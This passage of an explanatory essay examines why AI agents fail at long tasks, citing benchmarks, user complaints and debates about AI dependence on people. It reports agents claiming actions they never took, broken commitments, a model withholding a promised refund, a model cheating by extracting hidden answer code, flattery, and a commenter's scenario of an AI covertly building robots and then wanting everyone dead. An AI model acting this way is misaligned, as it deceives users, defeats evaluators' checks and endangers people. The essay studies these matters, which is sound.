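An agent can also carry out each step well but lose sight of the goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in a simulated trading environment and then exposed them to competing objectives. All the models drifted to some extent, though the most reliable, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns in the accumulated text, which resembles what Sinha and colleagues found with errors.

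Users also complain about drift. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for cases where an agent handled delegated work in a way its user did not expect. An AI classifier found 6,623.

| What the user reported | Share of reported cases |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
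| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the agreed or expected course | 11.5% |
| Claimed actions it had not taken | 10.3% |
| Stopped before the task was done | 4.5% |
| Made an unexpected or overcomplicated plan | 1.8% |
| Kept to a plan that events had overtaken | 0.5% |

In these figures, users report departures from the agreed course more than six times as often as faulty plans. This seems to support the claim that agents are better at planning than at following through, but the figures probably undercount faulty plans. Mittal and colleagues left out cases where the agent wasn't able to do the task, and many of those would involve bad plans. Users are also more likely to notice that an agent has ignored an approved plan than that the plan was mediocre.

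The shares don't show how common each failure is either, because people choose what to post. Mittal and colleagues checked this by describing the failures to 73 experienced users and asking which they had encountered. The resulting ranking was unrelated to the Reddit ranking. Excessive flattery accounted for 1.3% of the reported cases, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it.

The most frequent complaint is that agents get stuck in loops, a problem with no obvious human equivalent. One user described a looping coding agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. A person who is getting nowhere usually becomes bored and gives up, which wastes less effort than carrying on for ever. Boredom may be more useful than it seems, and agents that lack it need another way to notice that they have stopped making progress.

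The share of complaints about agents not following instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% over the period, while the share about agents running too long, overspending or stopping early rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents have got better at following instructions and that users have responded by giving them larger tasks.

### Running a shop

Running a shop tests all of this at once, because it takes a great many easy decisions. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs gave agents $500 to run a simulated vending machine and charged them $2 a day. The agents had to order stock, set prices and collect the takings, in runs that could exceed 20 million tokens.

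Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But every model had runs that went badly wrong, usually after a small mistake about a delivery. In one, Claude tried to restock before the goods had arrived, concluded that the business had failed and decided to close it. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, Claude tried to report the charges to the FBI as a crime. These breakdowns did not tend to happen when the model's context window filled up, so a full context window was not the main cause.

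These failures look like the compounding errors that Sinha and colleagues measured. An agent that believes it has been robbed will base its next several steps on that belief, even if it is good at ordering stock. The average also leaves out most of what an owner would care about, since a business that usually prospers but occasionally collapses may be worth less than one with steady, modest profits.

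Later models do considerably better. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ended a harder version, which simulates a full year, with about $8,000 on average. Andon Labs had estimated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000. Opus 4.6 also promised a customer a refund, then reasoned that every dollar counted and did not send it. Breaking that promise was quite consistent with pursuing profit, unlike Claudius's habit of giving discounts to anyone who asked.

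The real shop in Anthropic's office improved too. Claudius's assets fell from about $1,000 to less than $800 in its first month, but newer models and stricter procedures later largely ended its losses. Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, another Claude model called Seymour Cash, to keep it focused on profit, but this helped much less. Seymour Cash approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and the two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". A supervisor built from the same model as its subordinate is likely to lose focus in the same way.

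### How fast the horizons have grown

The strongest evidence against expecting long plans to keep failing is how fast METR's measurements have risen. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) recounts that GPT-4 could complete tasks of about four minutes in 2023, and that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks by February 2026. In May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". On Ord's model, going from four minutes to 12 hours requires the risk of failure per minute to fall by a factor of 180.

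Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. If they are right, execution is one of the main things that has been improving, and the trend is direct evidence against the premise that the causes of failure will last.

The latest figures are much less certain than the trend. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6, for example, ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. To measure a horizon, it needs some tasks that the agent fails, and the best agents now complete many of the hardest ones. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the version that METR (2026) introduced in January take a person eight hours or more.

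With so few hard tasks left, small decisions by the analysts change the result. In March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In June METR (2026) found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested the same way. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. An agent that cheats like this is certainly pursuing something persistently over many steps, but passing the test is poor evidence that it can do the work.

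The time a task takes people is also a less regular measure of difficulty than it looks. Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so early progress looks faster than it was. This doesn't obviously affect the more recent doublings, because the relation between time and difficulty is close to regular for longer tasks.

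### Work outside the test suite

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on limitations that METR itself published: a program can score every task, there are no other agents to deal with, resources are rarely tight, and a single mistake rarely has severe consequences. The last limitation matters for accumulating error, because a plan is much more fragile when one slip can't be undone. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. The trend is still informative about agents, though, because models that score higher on METR's tasks have also tended to run shops better.

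Companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often agents completed the company's research tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

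Success on the longer tasks is higher than a constant failure rate would predict. If the shorter tasks average about three hours and the longer ones about six, a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would predict about 21% on the longer ones, but OpenAI reports 35%. METR's data show the same pattern, and the cause is ambiguous in both cases.

Agents look much less reliable when the standard is raised to 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that agents meet it only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could reach 80% success on tasks of about four hours. Some of the gap comes from how people measure task length, because an expert who knows a project may finish in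 minutes what takes METR's testers hours. Naam says this could account for as much as a factor of ten, but that forecasts based on benchmarks are at least 33 times the companies' figures.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing. That is harder to judge from a few months of data, especially since researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve. But the 80% figures are the relevant ones for leaving an agent alone with a long project, and they suggest that an agent in a real workplace still needs someone to check on it many times a day.

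Agents also gain less from longer effort than people do. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 each to spend. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, achieved an improvement of about 1.5%, and two older models achieved none that held up when checked. METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 for each 1%, though this figure is very uncertain, and that agents are better value only on small budgets, up to $3,300 at most. The people METR interviewed said they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work, so much of a larger budget seems to pay for persisting through failure.

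METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises them from a report in MIT Technology Review.

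An agent that works for hours and produces a test nobody wants has followed through on a bad plan. The comparison with clever, idle people suggests a different weakness, a lack of persistence, but more persistence would not have made the agent's tests more useful to METR's staff.

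## Limits of time, memory and computation

An agent may follow a bad plan because it lacks the time, memory or computation to look for a better one. Every physical agent has limited amounts of all three. These limits do not depend on human biology, so they are more certain than any other cause of failure to apply to AI systems too, though it is less certain how much failure they explain.

### Too many plans to check

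Suppose an agent can choose among ten actions at each step. It has 100 possible plans of two steps, 1,000 of three steps and 10ⁿ of n steps. A computer that checks a billion plans a second would need about 28 hours to check all the 14-step plans and about 3,200 years to check all the 20-step ones. A computer a thousand times faster could check plans only three steps longer in the same time.

Planning can be easy even when there are many possible plans. Navigation software finds the shortest route between two towns almost instantly, because it can rule out most routes without examining them. But no such shortcut seems to exist for planning in general. Planning problems are often described by listing each action's preconditions and effects. In 1994 the computer scientist Tom Bylander proved that, for problems described this way, deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is "PSPACE-complete",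 meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve all such problems quickly, though nobody has proved it.

This result concerns the worst case, and many real planning problems are much easier. Still, an agent that has to deal with whatever comes up can't count on finding the best plan in time. *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents* concludes that finding optimal plans cannot be a realistic agent's objective.

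### Good enough

Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) made a similar point about people. Economists had assumed an "economic man" who knows his circumstances well, has stable preferences and can calculate which option is best. Simon thought real people's rationality is *bounded*, because information is costly and nobody can know all the consequences of a decision. According to the entry *Herbert Alexander Simon* in The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics, he argued that people therefore "satisfice", or accept an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best.

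Suppose an agent running a shop calls wholesalers whose offers are equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100 to it. If it accepts the first offer above 80, it will make five calls on average and get an offer worth about 90. If it calls 20 wholesalers and takes the best offer, it will get about 95, so it makes 15 extra calls to gain five points. The choice of threshold matters a great deal. An agent that holds out for an offer above 99 will need 100 calls on average, while one that accepts anything above 10 will usually take the first offer and get only about 55.

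Satisficing can look like laziness to someone with a higher threshold. The coding agent that opened 11 of 80 files may have settled for a standard its user would have rejected.

### What a settled plan is for

Choosing a good-enough plan saves effort only if the agent then stops choosing. This idea is central to Michael Bratman's account of intention, which *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turns into a design for an artificial agent. An agent that has decided to attend a meeting doesn't need to keep asking how best to spend the afternoon. It can work out how to get there, ignore options that would make it miss the meeting, and plan its evening assuming it went.

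For this to work, plans have to be fairly stable, because an agent that constantly reconsiders them saves nothing. They should also be partial, since the world may change before the details matter. For example, someone can decide to buy a book today and decide later whether to pay in cash or by card. If they had planned to pay in cash and then spent it all at lunch, they would have to revise the plan.

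The proposed agent stores its beliefs, its desires, the methods it knows and the plans it has adopted. One process looks for ways to fill in those plans, and another looks for unexpected opportunities and threats. A filter discards any option that conflicts with an existing plan. The agent weighs only the options that pass, unless an override detects something important enough to reopen the plan. For example, a fire alarm should interrupt an agent that is planning its route to a meeting, but an advertisement for a concert probably shouldn't.

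When an option conflicts with the plan, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Fresh thought would change the plan | Fresh thought would leave the plan alone |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reconsiders | It switches to a better plan | It wastes time |
| The agent carries on | It persists wrongly | It saves time |

An ideal agent would reconsider a plan only when doing so would change its mind, but it can't be certain of that without doing the deliberation it is trying to avoid. Cariani points out in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that the check for whether to reconsider must take much less computation than full deliberation, so it can't predict the result perfectly. If it could, the agent would not need to deliberate at all. He proposes that an agent reopen a plan when a conflicting option looks valuable enough in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no computation.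 This rule will miss options whose advantages take longer to see.

People and machines may need different rules about when to reconsider a plan. Bratman later conjectured that designers of AI planners might do better with a more thoroughly consequentialist theory, which judges everything by its results, than with the theory he favoured for people. The design assumes only that thinking takes time and that the world can change meanwhile, not that the agents using it think like humans.

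### Bold and cautious agents

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested how often an agent should reconsider its plans. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid in which holes appear and disappear, and an agent scored points by reaching a hole before it vanished. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's speed and measured the share of available points each agent collected.

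"Bold" agents finished a plan before reconsidering, while "cautious" ones reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, since cautious ones wasted time checking plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when it changed fast, because they noticed sooner when a hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared.

A calculation shows how the advantage can switch. Suppose every hole is ten steps away, each step takes a second, and a hole has a fixed chance of vanishing each second. The bold agent always walks all ten steps. The cautious one stops after each step to check whether the hole is still there, and sets off for a new one if it isn't. The table gives the number of holes each agent reaches in 1,000 seconds. The last column is for an agent that learns immediately, without spending time on checks, when its hole has vanished.

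| Chance of vanishing each second | Bold | Cautious, 0.1-second checks | Cautious, 1-second checks | Free alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 86 | 45 | 95 |
| 10% | 35 | 45 | 13 | 54 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 8.7 |

When checks are quick, the cautious policy does slightly worse than the alternative in the slow world and clearly better in the faster ones. When checks are slow, it does worse in every world, because holes keep vanishing while the agent is checking on them. So more thought is not always the right response to a changing world. An alert that takes no time does better than both policies, which is why a quick override is so valuable. Real agents rarely get such an alert.

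No single level of commitment is best everywhere. An agent could adjust its level to its surroundings, but it would need time to learn how fast they were changing and would sometimes get this wrong. Finite agents will therefore fail at some of their plans. When targets have a 10% chance of vanishing, even the agent with free alerts abandons about 65% of its trips. An observer could mistake this for an inability to finish anything, although the agent gives up only when its target is gone.

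### Thinking instead of acting

Language-model agents also have to divide their effort between thinking and acting. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, gave 19 models real software faults to repair and analysed about 4,000 attempts. They defined *overthinking* as relying too heavily on internal reasoning and failing to seek or use information from the environment. Some agents made increasingly elaborate plans but carried out little of them. Some issued several actions at once, each depending on the one before, without waiting to see whether the first had worked. Others stopped early because of an outcome they had predicted but not checked.

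Another language model scored each attempt for overthinking from 0 to 10, without being told whether the repair had succeeded. Its scores correlated strongly with those of four experts on a sample of 20 attempts. Models trained to reason at length averaged 3.5, compared with 2.2 for the others. Models with higher overthinking scores tended to repair fewer faults.

The researchers could use the scores to save money. With high reasoning effort, OpenAI's o1 model repaired 29.1% of the faults at a cost of $1,400. With low effort, it repaired 21.0% for $400. Running it twice with low effort and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score raised this to 27.3%, for $800. Three low-effort attempts raised it to 30.3%, slightly above the high-effort result, for $1,200.

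"Overthinking" is a slightly misleading name for what the scores measured. o1 scored 2.77 on low effort and 2.43 on high effort, so more reasoning went with slightly less overthinking. The problem seems to have been that the agents didn't check their reasoning against their environment, however long or short it was. The correlation between overthinking and failure is also hard to interpret, because smaller models overthought more in the two model families where Cuadron and colleagues compared sizes, and smaller models are usually worse at repairing software anyway.

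At least some of the problem came from the software around the model. When the researchers let o1 use its built-in format for calling tools, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. A similar change raised performance on another test only from 36% to 41%, so the researchers doubt that the format explains the whole improvement. The models are now old, so the study can't show how often current agents overthink.

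*Sleeping Machines*, a developer's account of about 20 deployments, reports the same problem in practice, with agents that never stop planning as the most expensive failures. It recommends a budget of time and computation that forces them to act. Such a budget would also limit the unproductive loops that users complain about, which Tang, Jin and colleagues had already described in *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (2024).

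An agent that never stops planning may lack a good rule for when to stop. It looks like a person who never feels ready to start, but it may not be putting off anything it minds doing. If so, its failing would be easier to fix than procrastination. A budget for planning would make it stop, but the right budget is hard to choose, because one that is too small will cut off plans that needed more thought.

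### Hurrying to finish

An agent also needs to know how much of its budget is left. In *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, describes a model that took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it believed its context window was nearly full, even when it had plenty of room. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, though it gave very precise estimates.

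Cognition called this "context anxiety". Telling the model at the start not to wrap up early was not enough, so the company repeated the reminder at the end of the prompt. It also had success with switching on a version with a context window of a million tokens but capping use at 200,000. The model then behaved as if it had plenty of room and stopped taking the shortcuts.

A false belief is enough to explain the behaviour, without the emotion that the word "anxiety" suggests. If an agent believes it is about to run out of room, it makes sense to finish something usable first. A student who misreads the clock in an exam and thinks there is less time left than there is will rush the last question for the same reason. The remedy is consistent with this explanation, since it presumably worked by changing the model's belief about how much room it had.

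Cognition did not publish a rate for the behaviour, but Anthropic, which makes the model, saw it too. In its own long coding projects, Anthropic found that summarising earlier text to free up space did not stop Sonnet 4.5 from hurrying. It had to clear the context window and start a fresh agent with a handover note. The behaviour, which had looked strikingly human, largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, released about two months after Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further, saying that it was "gone" and that the restarts had become "dead weight".

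### Deciding what to remember

A model's context window is still limited, and problems can start before it is full. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) discusses "context rot", in which a model gets worse at using the text in its window as that text grows. Developers respond by summarising old text, deleting the results of old tool calls or having the agent save notes in files.

All of these methods involve deciding what to keep before knowing what later steps will need. Cognition considered leaving the decision to Sonnet 4.5, which often wrote notes for itself without being asked. But the model sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and it did worse when it relied on its own notes than when it used Cognition's memory system. It sometimes used more tokens writing notes than solving the problem.

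Bad memory can make an agent look stubborn. *Sleeping Machines* describes an agent that tried four wrong fixes and then returned to the first as if it were new, apologising each time and promising not to repeat the mistake. The Claude Code bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning also made it "seem forgetful and repetitive", in Anthropic's words. Both agents needed a record of what they had already tried rather than more willpower.

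Anthropic's newer system keeps a complete log of events outside the context window, and the agent can fetch any part of it. This keeps information from being lost, but the agent still has to realise that it needs something and look for it. Luna, the San Francisco shop manager, seems not to have done this with its attendance policy.

Larger windows may not remove the difficulty either. HumanLayer's *Long-Context Isn't the Answer* reports that, when using a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with a million-token window, the company had to manage the model's context more aggressively to keep it on track. It compares the larger window to a bigger haystack with the same needle in it. This is a vendor's experience, not a controlled experiment, and most of the other accounts of memory here also come from companies describing their own products. They describe the same problem but give little evidence of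 how often it makes a plan fail.

### Larger budgets

One objection is that machines can have far more time, memory and computation than people. A person can hold only a few things in mind at once, while developers can give an agent a longer context window and a perfect log, and run a thousand copies of it. Cariani accepts that an agent with effectively unlimited computation for its task doesn't need Bratman's filter, because it can reconsider everything. But he doubts that an agent could do all the planning we would want from it this way. His examples are choosing when to change the subject of a conversation and finishing a half-written script, where the options are too open-ended to search by brute force.

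Bigger budgets help. Anthropic asked one agent to build a program for making video games, then gave the same request to a team of three agents, one to plan, one to build and one to test. The team cost more than 20 times as much. The single agent's game did not respond to the controls, while the team's game was playable but had faults. With the next model, Opus 4.6, the builder could handle much of the work that had needed a tester, but the tester still helped with work at the edge of the builder's ability.

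Agents will probably keep running into this limit, for two reasons. The first is that people give better agents harder work, as many users seem to have done with coding agents, and an agent with ambitious goals of its own might also take on harder work as it improves. In the example with ten actions per step, a million times more computation lets an exhaustive search look only six steps further ahead, and a somewhat harder goal could require all six. The second reason is competition. Bratman and colleagues observe that no agent really has its environment to itself. If rival agents make the holes vanish and every agent becomes ten times faster, the holes also vanish ten times faster, and no agent reaches a larger share of them than before.

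The first reason is weaker than it looks from the arithmetic, because agents rarely need to search every plan. If a 20-step problem splits into four independent parts of five steps each, the agent has 400,000 short plans to check instead of 10²⁰ long ones. Many goals also don't get harder as agents get more computation, such as enforcing an attendance policy in a small shop. An agent with computation to spare could make itself very unlikely to overlook that policy. An agent choosing its own goals could also leave itself a margin, as sensible people do when they expect delays.

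Competition cancels the benefit of a larger budget only if rivals' budgets grow too, and people's don't grow much. When each hole has a 10% chance of vanishing each second, the bold agent in the grid reaches 35% of the holes it sets out for. If it alone became ten times faster, it would cross the same distance in one second and reach 90%. It would still fail sometimes, but far less often than its slower rivals.

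## Dependence on other people and other agents

Most substantial plans include steps that an agent can't carry out alone, however well it plans and however disciplined it is. An agent that became ten times faster would still have to wait for a delivery. People depend on one another in the same way, and some writers think that an advanced AI's dependence on people would give it a reason to look after them.

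### Hands, supplies and consent

An agent can need others for physical work, supplies or consent. If it has no body, it needs someone else to do the physical steps, as when Claudius waited for somebody to fill the fridge. It needs supplies such as electricity, chips, cooling and spare parts to keep running. It needs consent when someone else controls what it wants, such as a bank account, a lease or a customer's money.

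These needs are easy to confuse because one person often meets all of them. A technician who replaces a broken chip provides hands, brings a part that a factory made, and has agreed to come. But each need would end in a different way. Good robots would end the need for hands, but they wear out too, so they would add to the need for supplies. An automated industry that could build and repair everything, including itself, would end the need for supplies.

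An agent with its own robots and factories would still need the consent of others. For example, it couldn't make anyone buy what it sells. It could persuade, pay, deceive or threaten people, or take what it wants without asking, but all of these take effort and can fail.

### Why people achieve more together

Cegłowski, who told the story of the idle roommate, also argued that a lone genius can't do much, because a civilisation's power comes from combining many people's intelligence and experience. One person has too little time for a large project. A working life lasts roughly 80,000 hours, so a project that keeps 1,000 people busy for five years would take one person about 125 working lives. Nobody can learn more than a small part of what such a project requires. Nearly everyone also relies on tools and materials that strangers made. For example, surgeons use scalpels they can't make, from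 manufacturers who probably can't mine iron.

MIRI replied that the opposite is true, because software can combine intelligence more easily than people can. A rack of servers could hold "multiple villages of Einsteins", and whatever one learned, the others could have almost at once. Software can pool experience too. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, will see 100,000 in 20 years. Britain's National Health Service deals with about that many every 3.6 hours. MIRI estimated that a system that learned from one year of the service's data would have the equivalent of 50,000 years of medical experience.

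This addresses the shortage of hours and knowledge well, but it helps less with tools and materials, because a group of brilliant agents on a server still needs electricity and chips that somebody else produces.

### A machine that can break

Mark Neyer, who used to work on keeping Google's data centres running, bases an argument on the need for supplies. *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* (Neyer, 2022) responds to a paper that modelled an agent gathering resources to pursue a goal. In that model, extra resources never leave the agent worse off, and a powerful agent will reshape the places where people live unless its goal gives those places some value of their own.

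Neyer objects to three simplifications in the model: the agent knows everything about the universe, it exists independently of the resources it uses, and those resources never wear out. He thinks each would be harmless alone. For example, an agent that knew everything could plan around decay. But a real agent would consist of parts that break, and it would know only roughly what keeps them working.

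If one of an AI agent's processors fails, the agent needs someone in the data centre to replace it, a manufacturer that still makes that processor, and international trade to deliver it. The same goes for memory chips, cables, pumps and fans. The agent can't easily list everyone it depends on. It needs a power station, so it presumably also needs the people who work there, and perhaps the people who feed them.

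An agent may destroy itself if it dismantles something it wrongly thinks it doesn't need, whereas keeping something it doesn't need only means giving up some resources or growing more slowly than a rival. If it values a warehouse of equipment at 1 and its own survival at a million, it should leave the warehouse alone when there is more than a one-in-a-million chance that dismantling it would eventually shut the agent down. Neyer concludes that the agent's safest policy may be to support all the complex agents around it, including people.

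The reasoning seems sound for the people who keep the agent running, as long as it needs them, but Neyer extends it too far. An agent could be fairly sure that it doesn't depend on a particular retired couple or a remote fishing village. It should also become less uncertain about whom it depends on as it learns, and a capable agent with so much at stake would have good reason to study its own supply chain. Even an agent that needs people might not treat them well.

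### Gradual replacement and forced labour

Richard Ngo, a researcher on AI risk who commented on the essay, thought the argument counts against suddenly killing people but not against gradually replacing them through automation. He wrote that automation happens by default, since people are cheap now but won't always be the cheapest option. It would also take decisions about the future away from people, which would suit an AI whose goals conflict with theirs. He also pointed out that many rulers who needed cheap labour got it by enslaving people.

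Neyer welcomed the distinction and asked what gradual replacement would look like. He suggested that one warning sign would be a sealed data centre where machines repair everything and only discarded electronics are needed from outside. Based on his experience at Google, he thought in 2022 that this was a long way off. He wrote that even getting a robot to re-seat optical cables reliably is very hard.

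He was less willing to accept that machines will become cheaper than people. The human body is made of common materials, runs on about 90 watts, repairs itself and reproduces. It can both unplug a cable and debug a program. A robot that did all this but required scarcer materials would have to be very good to be worth building, since the agent could use the same resources directly for its goal.

Neyer agreed that slavery was a real risk but doubted that an AI could enslave people without a single world government, because free countries would attack its hardware. This is his weakest answer, because past rulers forced people to work in their own territory despite hostile neighbours, and an AI that controlled one well-defended country might do the same. If so, the need for labour would protect people's lives for a time but not their freedom.

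### A dependence the agent could end

Donald Hobson, another commenter, thought Neyer was describing only an AI's early days, and that an AI would soon end its reliance on chips made by people. In one of his scenarios, the AI poses as a chief executive who works remotely and sets up a small robotics company. It then has robots build more robots in an isolated place. The robots could take ten times as long as people over every task, because the AI is in no hurry. It needs only to reach the point where it can do without human help, after which it would want everyone dead.

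Hobson also denied that people are efficient. They need food, which depends on photosynthesis, and he estimated that photosynthesis is about a tenth as efficient as solar panels. They take years to train, whereas a welding robot can start as soon as it receives its instructions. They also cause trouble when they are treated badly, and sometimes even when they aren't. Anyone the agent depends on is therefore a risk to it as well as a help.

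Neyer's comments to Ngo offer a partial answer. A global supply chain that repairs itself already exists, so building another would be expensive and risky, and if people are unpredictable, an AI has reason not to provoke them. But Hobson's AI can build its own slowly while still using the human economy, as a company keeps its old factory open until the new one works.

Hobson is much less convincing about how easy the replacement would be. He assumes that the AI will have self-repairing machines far better than anything in biology, with a chance of breakdown of around 10⁻⁴⁰. Ngo more usefully asked what an AI would have to invent before breakdown stopped being a serious risk, and whether nanotechnology is the only candidate, but the discussion never settled this. It is reasonable to think that an AI would depend on people for supplies for some time, but nobody has good grounds for saying how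 many years.

### Comparative advantage

A more general argument is that a powerful AI would always have something to gain from people, even if it were better than them at everything. It relies on the law of *comparative advantage*, which the economist David Ricardo described in the nineteenth century. Two parties can both gain from trade whenever they differ in how much of one good they must give up to make another. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) gives the example of two countries that want hot dogs and buns. One country is faster at making both, but trade still saves it one hour of work out of 26, and saves the slower country five hours out of 50.

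Suppose an agent can make 100 designs or do ten repairs in an hour, while a person can make one design or do one repair. In the time each takes to do one repair, the agent could make ten designs and the person only one. If the agent gives the person five designs for every repair the person does, both are better off than if they had worked alone.

Yudkowsky accepts the law but points out that it assumes both parties go on existing. Keeping a person alive takes land, food and energy, and the agent might have other uses for these. Suppose the person carries out eight repairs a day. If the agent did them itself, it would make 80 fewer designs, so the person's work is worth at most 80 designs a day to it. The agent gains from keeping the person only if it could make less than that with the resources the person lives on.

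| Situation | Designs the agent could make from the person's daily upkeep | Designs the person's work saves the agent | Agent's gain from keeping the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap upkeep | 50 | 80 | +30 |
| Expensive upkeep | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Cheap upkeep, better robots | 50 | 32 | −18 |

In the last row, the agent has better robots and gives up four designs to do a repair, down from ten. The person works as well as before and still has a comparative advantage in repairs, since they give up only one design per repair. But the agent now does better by taking the resources and doing the repairs itself. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which pulled carts as well as ever after cars arrived, but whose work was no longer always worth the hay they ate.

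The calculation can also favor sparing the weaker party. People could probably wipe out honeybees, but they protect them because bees pollinate crops and cost little to keep. The calculation also leaves out everything else that might stop the agent from taking a person's land, such as the law, other people's resistance or the agent's own concern for the person, and comparative advantage can't replace any of these.

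A very powerful agent might not spare people just because doing so would take little of what it has. Yudkowsky estimates that an agent that captured all of the Sun's output would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of it by leaving the Earth its sunlight. He compares this to asking a man with $170 billion for $77, which the man won't hand over just because he can afford to.

By Neyer's argument, if losing human help could mean losing everything, such an agent would have reason to give up the sunlight as long as the chance of needing people again was more than about one in two billion. But people might also interfere with the agent or build a rival to it. If the agent thought this was the larger danger, the same reasoning would count against them.

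### Hiring and copying

An agent can get things done in the physical world by hiring people, without waiting for robots. MIRI pointed out in 2017 that an internet connection is enough to trade shares, rent computers, email subordinates and hire people. It added that an AI that needed to put its cat in a carrier could find someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. This has proved correct, at least on a small scale, since Luna hired the staff of its shop.

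An agent that hires people to do physical work depends on their consent. It has to find willing people, pay them, and respond when they don't do the work, which Luna was slow to do. If an agent had something to hide, anyone it hired might notice something odd, and this risk of discovery affects the chance of a takeover.

When the work is mental, an agent can copy itself instead of getting help from others. A company that needs 50 more programmers has to find and train them, while an agent can run 50 more copies of itself if it has the hardware. But the copies increase its need for chips and electricity, and they help only if they cooperate.

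Neyer thinks copies of an agent might not trust each other. He imagines an agent running in two data centres, where each copy comes to believe the other is damaged. A switch that lets the original turn off its copy doesn't solve this, because the original might be the damaged one. Hobson finds it odd that the agent would cooperate with people, whose goals differ from its own, while fearing an exact copy of itself. Ngo says he might not fully trust copies of himself but would trust them far more than the rest of the world.

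How much an agent should trust its copies depends partly on what it wants. An agent that wants the world to contain as many paper clips as possible gains whenever its copy makes one, but an agent that wants its own shop to earn the most money gains nothing when its copy opens a shop across the road.

To settle disagreements between copies, Hobson suggests running three and taking a majority vote. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. This should work well against the damage Neyer has in mind, because chips in different buildings don't usually fail at the same moment. It works badly against mistakes that come from the model itself. In METR's data, an agent's attempts at the same task usually all succeeded or all failed. If three copies always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is no more accurate than a single copy.

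### Copies as colleagues

Even copies of the same model with the same goal may work badly together. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked two agents running on the same model to add different features to one piece of software. The agents could message each other at any time, but each worked on its own copy of the code and couldn't see the other's changes. A pair succeeded if the researchers could combine their changes and the result passed the tests for both features. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that added both features itself.

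The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages to each other, but they succeeded about as often when they couldn't send any. Messages did reduce conflicting edits, especially when an agent opened with a plan. One pair agreed on exactly which lines each would edit but still failed because they never discussed what values their code should use.

Khatua and colleagues also examined 50 failures to find their causes. In 42%, an agent had heard what its partner was doing but carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent broke a commitment. One promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported doing so, but the check was missing from the combined code. In the remaining 26%, communication failed, for example because an agent didn't answer a direct question. The broken commitments are the same kind of failure as Claudius's abandoned plan to end discount codes, except that here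 another agent was relying on the plan.

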